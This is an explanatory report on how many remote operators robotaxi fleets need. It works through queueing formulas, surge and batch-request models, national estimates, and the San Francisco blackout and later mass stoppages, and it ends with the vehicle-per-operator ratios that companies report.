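Most control centres have several operators who can take a request from any vehicle. Staffing starts from the offered load, which is the number of requests arriving per minute multiplied by the handling time in minutes. If 100 robotaxis each send one request an hour and each request takes 60 seconds to handle, there are 100 minutes of work an hour, which is an offered load of 1.67 operators.

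The number of operators must exceed the offered load, or the queue will keep growing. Some spare capacity is also needed, because requests arrive unevenly and operators can't use idle time from a quiet period to handle a later rush.

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the probability that a request has to wait. It assumes each operator handles one request at a time. That fits the division of work in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), where a fleet manager watches many vehicles but a remote operator interacts with only one at a time.

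For *m* operators and an offered load of *a*, the formula has two parts:

- *X* = (*a*^*m* ÷ *m*!) × *m* ÷ (*m* − *a*)
- *Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*^(*m*−1) ÷ (*m* − 1)!

The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The results are:

- chance of waiting = *X* ÷ (*X* + *Y*)
- mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (*m* − *a*)

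With three operators for the 100 robotaxis, *X* is 1.74 and *Y* is 4.06, so 30 percent of requests have to wait. The mean wait across all requests is 0.30 × 60 ÷ 1.33, or about 13.5 seconds. For requests that have to wait, the average is 45 seconds.

| Vehicles | Operators | Vehicles per operator | Time operators are busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Mean wait, those that wait |
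|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 83% | 76% | 136 s | 180 s |
| 100 | 3 | 33 | 56% | 30% | 13.5 s | 45 s |
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 42% | 10% | 2.6 s | 26 s |
| 1,000 | 19 | 53 | 88% | 48% | 12.4 s | 26 s |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 83% | 34% | 6.1 s | 18 s |
| 1,000 | 24 | 42 | 69% | 6% | 0.5 s | 8 s |

A centre with two operators for 100 vehicles and one with 20 operators for 1,000 vehicles both have 50 vehicles per operator, but the mean wait is over two minutes in the smaller centre and about six seconds in the larger one. The wait is shorter in the larger centre because an operator is more likely to be free when a request arrives, and a rush in one district often coincides with a lull in another.

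The benefit depends on operators sharing the work. If each of the three operators in the small centre served only their own third of the fleet, the mean wait would rise from 13.5 to about 75 seconds. Splitting the large centre into two separate teams of ten would nearly triple its mean wait, to 17.6 seconds. Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of request, which divides the pool in a similar way unless many agents are certified for several types.

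Operators can have too much work even when waits are short. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The 20 operators in the example are busy 83 percent of the time. Keeping them below 70 percent would take 24 operators and reduce the ratio to 42 vehicles each. In a large centre, fatigue may therefore limit the number of vehicles per operator before waiting does.

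### What happens when requests surge

The large centre serves more vehicles per operator partly because it runs with less spare capacity. Its 20 operators can handle 20 requests a minute, and 16.7 normally arrive. A 20 percent rise in the request rate uses up the spare capacity, and so does an increase in handling time from 60 to 72 seconds. The small centre with three operators could absorb a rise of up to 80 percent.

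Suppose a citywide event makes every vehicle ask for help five times as often. The 1,000 robotaxis now send 83 requests a minute, but the operators can still handle only 20, so the queue initially grows by 63 vehicles a minute.

The queue eventually stops growing because stopped vehicles make no new requests. After ten minutes, more than 400 vehicles are stopped. If the disruption continues, the fleet settles at about 760 vehicles stopped and 240 driving. Each vehicle then drives for 12 minutes on average, waits 37 minutes for an operator and gets one minute of help. The centre would need at least 84 operators to keep up with the original rate of 83 requests a minute.

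Good average waits on ordinary days therefore say little about an event like the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### Which request goes first

Erlang C also treats every request as equally urgent, with operators answering in order of arrival. A car stopped across a tram line would then wait as long, on average, as one stopped in a parking bay.

When few requests are urgent, handling them first adds little to the wait for the others. Suppose a tenth of the requests in the large centre are urgent and go to the front of the queue, but operators always finish the request they are working on. The mean wait for urgent requests falls from 6.1 seconds to 1.1, and the mean wait for the others rises only to 6.6. In the centre with three operators, urgent requests still wait 6.3 seconds on average, because with fewer operators it takes longer for one to become free.

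If half of all requests were urgent, the rule would help much less. It also depends on identifying the urgent ones correctly.

Answering the quickest requests first reduces the average wait when handling times vary. If one car needs 10 seconds of help and another needs 70, starting with the shorter request makes the second car wait 10 seconds, whereas starting with the longer one makes the first car wait 70. But a steady supply of quick requests could keep a long one waiting indefinitely, so a centre would need to raise a request's priority as it gets older.

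Waits also depend on how much handling times vary. Erlang C assumes a particular spread, with many short requests and a few long ones. By a standard approximation, the mean wait would be about half what the formula predicts if every request took exactly 60 seconds. It would be longer than predicted if a few very slow requests made up much of the work. To predict its waits accurately, a centre therefore needs to know the spread of its handling times as well as the average.

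### Requests that arrive in batches

The formula's riskiest assumption is that vehicles get stuck independently. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fallen tree. The first vehicle to reach it may need help, and those close behind may soon need help for the same reason.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops a staffing model for an extreme case, in which one vehicle creates hundreds of jobs at once. A car heading into an uncertain situation would send its data to the control centre, where software would simulate many ways the next few seconds could unfold. Many operators would say what the car should do in each simulation, so that the car has their answers ready when it reaches the situation.

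They found that the number of operators needed grows in direct proportion to the batch size but more slowly than the number of batches. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times as much traffic as Minneapolis, but at peak hour it would need only about 1.8 times as many operators. Doubling the batch size would double the number of operators needed in both cities. A planner who counted the jobs correctly but assumed they arrived separately would always hire too few operators.

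Even so, large batches don't necessarily make remote help uneconomic. Daw and colleagues modelled driverless taxis in New York, assuming that each job took one minute and allowing a 0.1 percent chance that all operators would be busy. With 500 jobs per batch, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed at most one operator per taxi.

Ordinary control centres would have smaller batches, but even these increase the number of operators needed. Suppose the 1,000 robotaxis still send 16.7 requests a minute, but in groups of five arriving together. Under a normal approximation, which Daw and colleagues offer only as a rough guide, the centre needs about 31 operators to keep the chance of everyone being busy near 2 percent. If the requests arrived singly, it would need about 25.

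Hampshire and colleagues tried something similar for whole cities, making arrivals more variable. Their estimate for New York rose from 103 remote operators with independent arrivals to 122 with highly bursty ones. For Phoenix, it rose from 43 to 54, a larger percentage increase because bursts average out less in a smaller pool.

### Staffing a whole country

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) gives the most detailed national estimate of how many remote operators the United States would need if all its road vehicles drove themselves. About 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road at the busiest hour of a typical Friday.

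Nobody knew how often automated vehicles would ask for help, so Goodall estimated the rate from disengagements in California tests, which are occasions when a vehicle's automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. He allowed one, five or ten minutes for each request. His target was that a vehicle should be no more likely to need help when every operator was busy than an airline pilot is to become incapacitated, which happens about once in 4.3 million hours.

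The table shows some of his results. They include both 12-hour shifts and the staff who are on their days off.

| Driving time between requests | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 44 hours (Waymo's disengagement rate in 2017) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 397 hours (Waymo's rate in 2018) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
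| 10,000 hours | 220 | 878 | 1,658 |

In a pool this large, the number of operators is almost proportional to the request rate and the handling time. The safety target has little effect, since tightening it from one failure in a hundred hours to one in a billion added 6.3 percent to the staff. The effect would be larger in a small centre, where adding even one operator to a team of three increases the staff by a third.

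The disengagement rate is a weak substitute for the request rate. Test drivers initiated some disengagements, and Goodall notes that a vehicle without a driver may need help in situations that its software missed during testing. If each vehicle needed help once an hour instead of once every 397 hours, the estimate for five-minute requests would rise from 19,072 people to over 7 million.

The model also leaves out fatigue. With one request every 397 hours and five minutes to handle each, about 5,600 operators would be on duty at the daytime peak. The offered load would be about 5,300, so operators would be busy 95 percent of the time. Keeping that share below 70 percent would take about 7,600 operators.

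Goodall tested the system with a sudden evacuation that put an extra million vehicles on the road during the night shift's busiest hour, and 57 percent of requests had to wait. He gives a wait of 8 seconds for vehicles in the queue, but his formula produces the average for all requests, including those answered immediately. The requests that had to wait would wait about 14 seconds on average.

That emergency is mild, because it adds less than 6 percent to the traffic and assumes that each vehicle still requests help at the usual rate. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) considers a harsher case, in which every vehicle on the road in Boston needs a remote driver at once. It compares those 147,000 vehicles with the 19,072 operators from Goodall's earlier estimate, which includes people who are off duty. With about 5,600 operators on duty nationwide,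 each would have 26 Boston vehicles to help, which would take over two hours at five minutes per vehicle.

### Why the service target matters in a small city

Hampshire and colleagues estimated staffing for 52 American metropolitan areas. They assumed that a tenth of vehicles were driverless and that each driverless vehicle needed help once every 11,000 miles, for ten minutes at a time. In their main model, a request is turned away if no operator is free, and they set staffing so that this happened to at most one request in a thousand.

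Meeting this target in Buffalo takes 13 remote operators. Limiting the average wait to 20 seconds among vehicles that have to wait takes 35. With 13 operators, hardly any vehicle would wait, but those that did would wait about 75 seconds, because requests take so long to handle and few operators are about to finish one. In New York, the two targets require almost the same number of operators, 103 and 108. A company with a small fleet therefore needs to decide whether it wants waits to be rare or short.

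The researchers also report staffing for a stricter target, with only 0.1 percent of waits longer than a minute. Their figures match those for the 20-second target in every city, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one. With the natural logarithm, New York would need about 147 operators instead of 108.

The paper's headline result is that one remote operator could replace 14,840 human drivers. This is 200 million miles a year per operator divided by the 13,476 miles an average American drives. The 200 million is hard to reconcile with the paper's own city figures. New York's 103 operators would cover about 9.4 billion driverless miles a year, or 91 million each, which is less than half as much. Those 103 are also only the operators on duty at the peak hour, so the centre would have to employ several times as many to cover every shift.

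### Adding human workload and error

The Munich researchers Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, approached the problem through reliability. In one of their examples, a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes on average, each intervention takes 5 minutes, and the operator makes an error that interrupts the service once an hour. The average time between failures of the combined system is:

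1 ÷ (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes

With a perfect operator, it would be 20 minutes. An operator who steps in only after a vehicle has stopped can shorten the interruption, but making interruptions rarer would require closer monitoring or a more reliable vehicle.

Grabbe and colleagues then simulated automated shuttles on a 20 km trip, with one operator responsible for one, five or ten shuttles. Each shuttle needed help three, six or nine times an hour. In half of the cases, a dispatcher did the monitoring and assigned requests to the operator. The operator's workload began at 50 percent, fell while nothing happened, and rose by 5 points for each request for remote assistance and 15 for each period of remote driving. The researchers counted a case as workable if average workload stayed between 30 and 70 percent for an hour.

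Only three of the 18 combinations qualified:

- five shuttles needing help three times an hour, with no dispatcher
- five shuttles needing help six times an hour, with a dispatcher
- ten shuttles needing help three times an hour, with a dispatcher

Operators with a single shuttle were always underloaded. Those with five or ten were usually overloaded within 40 minutes.

Even in the workable cases, trips took longer as shuttles queued for help, and the scores for safety, efficiency and passenger satisfaction were all in the critical range by the time the last shuttle arrived. An operator's workload can look acceptable while vehicles wait far too long. The offered load explains these results, as it was at least 55 minutes of work an hour in both cases with a dispatcher. The operator faced 20 requests for assistance an hour, each taking at least two minutes, and five for remote driving, each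 taking at least three. These times include the minute each shuttle takes to stop.

The simulation can't establish a limit of five or ten vehicles, because its main inputs are assumptions. The researchers based the request rates on interviews with seven experts, most of them academics, and chose the workload points themselves. Each simulated operator had a fixed group of shuttles, which rules out the benefits of pooling, and served waiting shuttles in numerical order. The researchers suggest variable priorities and a standby operator for busy periods.

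Their request rates are more than a thousand times the 2018 Waymo rate that Goodall used. This largely explains why their model gives a handful of vehicles per operator and Goodall's gives thousands.

### When a person drives the whole trip

In services where a remote driver steers for the whole trip, handling time equals the trip's duration. The driver can serve other vehicles only while this one is parked, loading or waiting for a customer.

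*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) describes a simulated haulage service that replaced 250 truck drivers with 125 remote ones. The service needed fewer drivers because a remote driver can switch to another truck between trips, while a conventional driver stays with the same one. A company could use even fewer drivers by accepting longer queues, but the delays would offset some of the savings in wages.

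A ride-hailing service can improve when it has fewer remote drivers than cars. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, modelled a company whose remote drivers can take any car. If there are fewer drivers than cars, some cars are always idle, so a customer is more likely to have one nearby. The driver then spends less time reaching the pick-up and can start the next trip sooner. When demand is high relative to the number of cars, this gain can outweigh the effect of having fewer drivers.

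## How traffic and surroundings change the demand for help

The request rate, the handling time and the tolerable wait all depend on where the vehicles are driving, although the staffing formulas use fixed numbers for them. A robotaxi on a quiet suburban street may go for hours without needing help and can stop almost anywhere, but one joining a freeway may need an answer within seconds. Surroundings can also make many vehicles need help at once, as in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and Waymo's cars sent more requests than its agents could answer promptly.

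### How often vehicles need help

The situations in which an automated vehicle needs help vary from place to place. In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues interviewed 13 local safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, and used the interviews to compile 105 scenarios for remote intervention. The list helps designers decide what an operator's workstation has to handle, but they can't derive a request rate from it, because one common scenario may produce more requests than a hundred rare ones.

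Heavier traffic probably increases the rate of help requests, since a vehicle meets more drivers who won't let it in and more lorries blocking its lane. The main experiments on operator capacity, by Colley and colleagues and by Bogg and Birrell, didn't compare light traffic with heavy traffic, so their results can't show how many fewer vehicles an operator could serve at rush hour.

A low request rate can mean that cars are failing to detect situations in which they need help. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins describes one in which a car drove into a construction site without braking. A car that doesn't detect a closure wouldn't request help with it. Better detection of closures might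 therefore make the cars safer and also increase requests.

### How long a request takes

Surroundings can lengthen a request even after the operator has understood the problem. In the DLR left-turn experiment, for example, people had to wait for a gap in the traffic, and they would presumably have waited longer if it had been denser.

Flooding can make a request take far more of an operator's time. During a storm in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, a Waymo car with a passenger stopped at a flooded junction. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), operators remotely moved it into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. If one operator worked on it throughout, that request took as much operator time as 180 ten-second requests.

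Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who co-wrote the drone study with Mitchell, says such stoppages take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Her figure comes from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. It appears to cover incidents serious enough for city departments to record, so the average for all requests must be far lower.

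Even a few requests that long would strain a control centre. In the hypothetical centre with 20 operators for 1,000 robotaxis, requests usually take 60 seconds and operators are busy 83 percent of the time. If one request in a hundred took 20 minutes instead, the average would rise to 71 seconds and operators would be busy 99 percent of the time. The centre could avoid this by handing the hardest cases to a roadside crew or a separate team.

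### How long a stopped vehicle can wait

How long a stopped car can acceptably wait for help depends on who needs to get past it. During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. If these cars had stopped on a quiet side street, they might have inconvenienced only their passengers.

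On a freeway, a vehicle may need help sooner than any operator can give it. Hawkins says network delay becomes a big problem at 70 mph, when a vehicle has to respond in fractions of a second. The operator's thinking time is a bigger obstacle. A car at 70 mph travels about 5 metres during a network delay of 150 milliseconds, but about 180 metres in the 5.8 seconds that Mutzenich's participants needed to understand a scene. Remote assistance at that speed is useful only if the car can recognise the problem well in advance or reach the shoulder without help.

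Outsiders can rarely check how long vehicles wait or where. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, complains that Waymo redacts this information from its reports to the state, including where its cars stop away from the kerb. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and against robotaxi expansion, but the complaint is reasonable, because people can't judge the effect of a two-minute stop without knowing whether it happened in a parking bay or a bus lane.

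### Merges that cannot wait

The most detailed analysis of how traffic affects the number of operators needed concerns cars joining a highway. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) modelled a team of remote supervisors who take over automated cars for risky merges. A merge counts as risky if both the merging car and a vehicle already on the highway could reach the merge point within a window of five to eight seconds, the time people had needed to take control of a vehicle safely in an earlier study. The supervisor then drives for the whole merge, which the researchers assumed would take 15 to 60 seconds on average.

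To be cautious, the model assumes that any vehicle might accelerate as hard as it can. The farthest it could travel in the window is:

distance = speed × time + ½ × acceleration × time²

A vehicle that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared could cover about 98 metres in six seconds starting at 30 mph, and about 179 metres starting at 60 mph. Faster traffic therefore makes more merges risky.

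So does denser traffic. For vehicles spread at random around a loop of road, the chance that at least one could reach the merge point is no higher than:

number of vehicles × distance each could travel ÷ length of the loop

If each vehicle could cover 2 percent of the loop, the chance that a merge needs a supervisor would be at most 20 percent with ten vehicles and at most 40 percent with 20. In light traffic, doubling the number of vehicles could nearly double the number of merges that need a supervisor. In practice, crowded roads are usually slower, so speed and density have opposing effects. The model doesn't cover congestion that builds up around the merge point, so it can't show which effect would be larger at rush hour.

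A car that is about to merge can't wait in a queue for a supervisor. If every supervisor is busy, it merges unsupervised, which Hickert and colleagues count as a dangerous situation but not necessarily a crash. They calculate how often this happens with a formula related to Erlang C that assumes no waiting line.

By their formula, the 1,000 robotaxis would need more operators if requests for help could not wait. When requests can wait, 20 operators answer them after about six seconds on average. If they couldn't wait, the same operators would miss nearly 8 percent of them. Missing no more than one in a thousand would take 30 operators, and no more than one in a million would take 40. With 40, the ratio would fall from 50 vehicles per operator to 25, even though the vehicles would need no more help than before.

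Hickert and colleagues also tested whether automated cars could reduce the need for supervision by cooperating. Those already on the highway could share their planned movements, so that a merging car wouldn't have to allow for everything they might do. They could also slow down to open a gap, holding back any human drivers behind them. When automated cars made up 30 percent of traffic, one team of supervisors covered 99.9999 percent of risky merges with this cooperation and just over 90 percent without it.

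Traffic was hardest to supervise when it had roughly equal numbers of automated and human-driven vehicles. Adding automated cars creates more merges to supervise, but it also adds cars that can help. With a roughly even mix, there are many merges to supervise and still many unpredictable human drivers.

They also made a simpler estimate for a service that supervises every merge, risky or not. If a highway trip lasts 18 minutes and includes one merge that takes a minute to supervise, one person could in theory cover 18 vehicles on the highway. This assumes that the merges come one after another with no gaps or overlaps, which won't happen in real traffic.

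All of these results come from mathematical analysis, with no real or simulated operators. The modeled road has a single lane, and the researchers left the effect of cooperative braking on traffic for future work. If opening gaps caused jams farther back, cooperation could reduce the need for supervisors at one ramp but create requests for help elsewhere.

### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented surge with a shared cause began with a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E, which cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

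- **12 p.m.** Some traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo's cars treated them as four-way stops and had no notable trouble for several hours.
- **3 p.m.** Waymo began returning cars to its depots because some of its own buildings had lost power.
- **5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rose far above their normal level. Agents took longer than usual to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
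- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Waymo's cars could recognise a dark traffic signal and follow the rule for crossing, but as a precaution they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the larger outage that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

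Based on that number, timing seems to have mattered more than the total amount of work. If every crossing had required a one-minute confirmation, the cars would have needed about 117 hours of help. Waymo later said it has 70 agents on duty, who could provide that in an hour and 40 minutes if they had nothing else to do. But if all the requests had arrived within one hour, 117 agents would have had no spare time. Waymo's agents were also serving other cities, and the company hasn't published the number of requests or how long they took.

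City officials remember the early hours differently. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reports. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's emergency line and remote assistance were both overloaded, so officials had trouble reaching the company when they needed it to move cars.

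Waymo told the hearing that it had delayed stopping so that passengers could finish their trips. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had also been too optimistic.

### What the count of 1,593 stops means

The 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two each. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars had stopped more than once. KQED and SFCTA both mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when they reported that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled.

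The regulator defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can tell whether help was necessary without reviewing each case by hand. It also says that some cars had stopped because of congestion, another stationary vehicle or erratic drivers, rather than dark signals. The count therefore overstates how many cars were waiting for an agent's permission to cross a junction.

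After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders had moved two. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The 96 percent figure does not account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for an hour and then drove off would count as a success. The cars would have stood still for about 53 hours in total if each stop had lasted the minimum of two minutes, and about 530 hours if the average had been 20 minutes. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer. SFCTA says the company also declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

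### How waiting vehicles create more requests

A waiting car can cause more requests by holding up traffic. Suppose a robotaxi at a dark junction waits for an agent to confirm that it may cross. Drivers behind it start to pull around it, and the next robotaxi finds the junction harder to interpret and requests help too. With two requests in the queue, both cars may wait longer, and the traffic gets worse.

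A simple calculation shows how quickly this can grow. If each stopped car leads to *g* further requests on average before an operator releases it, the total is:

original requests ÷ (1 − *g*)

If each request for help causes an average of *g* further requests, ten original requests lead to a total of 12.5 when *g* is 0.2, 20 when it is 0.5, and 50 when it is 0.8. If *g* reaches 1, requests keep causing more requests until the company suspends the service or no robotaxis are still moving. Longer waits increase *g*, because a car that stands still for ten minutes holds up more traffic than one that moves after 30 seconds. Adding an operator at the start of a surge can therefore prevent some later requests by shortening waits.

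Waymo acknowledges that delayed answers added to congestion and that congestion caused some of the stops. It hasn't published enough data to estimate *g*, so the strength of the feedback that evening is unknown.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent first answers a request from a car trapped behind another, that car still can't move until the front car does. Smith suspects that companies in general have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many to answer, which could make delays much longer than the shortage of agents alone would. He labels this speculation about Waymo, but it would help explain how a backlog could last even if the total work was manageable.

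### What Waymo changed

Waymo's most important fix lets it mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there then have more context and send fewer requests about dark signals. This also keeps the feedback from starting, because a car that doesn't need an answer doesn't wait at the junction for one. But the software now makes some decisions that a person used to check. If it misjudges a certain kind of junction, many cars could repeat the mistake before anyone notices.

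Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. In December, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge in requests. An alert can shorten that delay only if someone has the authority to act on it.

Waymo says it has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, and SFCTA reports that the company has created a triage system to decide which problems to handle first. But Waymo couldn't say at the hearing how many extra people it had hired for surges. It also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software, which would keep cars away from emergencies.

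Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and he worried about what would happen after an earthquake. City supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for daily operation but not for a disaster.

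Another supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, questioned the use of agents in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference and that it can add agents as demand changes. The claim about location is plausible, since network delay adds almost nothing to a wait of several minutes. Waymo took full responsibility for its poor communication with the city, but it told the regulator that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that required new rules.

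Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars depend too much on people. In CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, he says they could have pulled over by themselves and blames regulators for requiring a 5G connection. CBS also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention the lost contact. The difference matters for future emergencies because adding operators won't help cars that have lost contact.

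### Mass stoppages since the blackout

On April 1, the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu had stopped in Wuhan at around 9 p.m. Nobody was injured, and police blamed a "system malfunction". Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. A screen in one car showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

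The surroundings in Wuhan made the stoppage much more dangerous and harder to resolve, though they didn't cause it. A car whose driving system has failed may be unable to follow an operator's instructions. In that case, crews have to go to the cars, and the limit is how quickly they can reach a hundred of them in moving traffic.

On July 4, 2026, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco. Clark (2026) reports about a dozen trapped cars in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives a higher but less precise count. Some cars ran out of battery power and had to wait for tow trucks. Remote operators could have done little, because no instruction can move a car through a packed street. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco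 seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies.

Waymo reduced its fleet to prepare for the storm of November 18, and suspended service across the Bay Area after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor. This figure isn't comparable to the much higher count from the blackout, which includes every stop of two minutes or more.

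Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storm's expected flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Parked cars need no help with flooded roads, so a pause prevents a surge in requests for help more reliably than extra staff could. But it leaves people without the service in bad weather, and it works only for predictable events, so the full fleet would still be on the road when an earthquake struck.

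### If every car in a city needed help

Robotaxis are still a small part of traffic, but Goodall considered a future in which all driving is automated and cars have no steering wheels, so passengers can't take over. His example is a government lockdown like the one in Boston after the 2013 marathon bombing. Officials could stop the cars by changing digital maps, placing traffic cones or jamming wireless signals.

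Even if all 19,072 remote operators in Goodall's national estimate were on duty and helping only Boston, each would have nearly eight of the city's 147,000 vehicles to help. The 147,000 figure is an average over day and night. Nationally, traffic at the busiest hour of a typical Friday is about twice the average, so if Boston follows the same pattern, around 300,000 vehicles could need help there in the afternoon rush.

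More operators might not solve the problem. If officials had jammed the wireless signals, no operator could contact the cars. If officials had closed the roads on digital maps, operators might be able to override the closures, but Goodall notes that the operators or their employers might refuse.

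## Ratios that companies report and rules that governments set

Few companies have said how many vehicles they run per remote operator, and the published figures range from 3 to 43. A government can limit this ratio directly, set deadlines for answering and clearing the road, or require a company to have enough staff without saying how many. In 2026, California's legislature considered a fixed ratio but dropped it before the bill became law.

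### The published ratios

Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles on February 17, 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The figures for two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony AI, come from Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine. It took them from the newsletter AV Market Strategist, which had followed the companies' calls with investors.

| Company | Vehicles per operator | When |
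|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | February 2026 |
| WeRide | 40 | 2025 |
| WeRide | 10 | A year earlier |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia only | 3 | 2026 |
| Pony AI | 20 | 2026 |

Investors follow these ratios because they affect running costs. WeRide plans to have 2,600 robotaxis by the end of 2026. It would need 260 operators on duty if each supervised 10 vehicles, 65 if each supervised 40, and 867 at the Saudi ratio.

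Elektroniktidningen treats the ratio as a sign of how mature the technology is, but notes that the companies drive in different places and differ in many details. WeRide's fourfold rise in a year may well reflect better software, but it could also reflect a larger team sharing work more efficiently. The Saudi figure is weak evidence of how much help the cars need, because a new service with nine vehicles and three operators would have the same ratio even if the operators had almost nothing to do.

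Neither Tesla nor Zoox gave Senator Markey a ratio. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Tesla's California service has human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators, so even if Tesla published a ratio for that service, it would be hard to compare with Waymo's.

### What 43 vehicles per agent leaves out

Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include those that are parked, charging or under repair. The company doesn't say how many are on the road at a time, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. Its cars drive about four million miles a week, or about 24,000 in an average hour. If they average 15 mph in city traffic, including stops at lights, about 1,600 are on the road at once. That is about 23 per agent, compared with 43 when the whole fleet is counted. The ratio would be higher at rush hour and lower at night.

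The 70 agents also do different jobs. About half of them work in the United States, including everyone on the Event Response Team, so that team could have up to 35 members. Waymo therefore has somewhere between 43 and 86 vehicles for each agent outside the team.

Counting employees instead of people on duty would change the ratio even more. Keeping 70 desks occupied around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. By that count, Waymo could report 10 vehicles per agent without changing anything in its control centres. Elektroniktidningen doesn't specify whether WeRide and Pony AI count employees or people on duty.

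### Two request rates behind the same ratio

The ratio also doesn't measure how busy the agents are. If all 43 vehicles are driving, they would send 43 requests an hour if each sent one an hour, but only about four if each sent one every ten hours.

| For each agent | One request per vehicle per hour | One request per vehicle every ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between requests | 84 seconds | 14 minutes |
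| Time busy, at 30 seconds per request | 36% | 4% |
| Time busy, at two minutes per request | 143% | 14% |

An agent in the first column could keep up with 30-second requests but not with two-minute ones, which would take 86 minutes of work every hour. An agent in the second column would be idle most of the time in either case.

The request rate also determines how large a surge the team can absorb. If each request takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 agents could handle a 2.8-fold increase from the higher rate, or a 28-fold increase from the lower one. Waymo hasn't said how much requests increased during the San Francisco blackout, so the backlog that evening can't be used to work out the normal rate.

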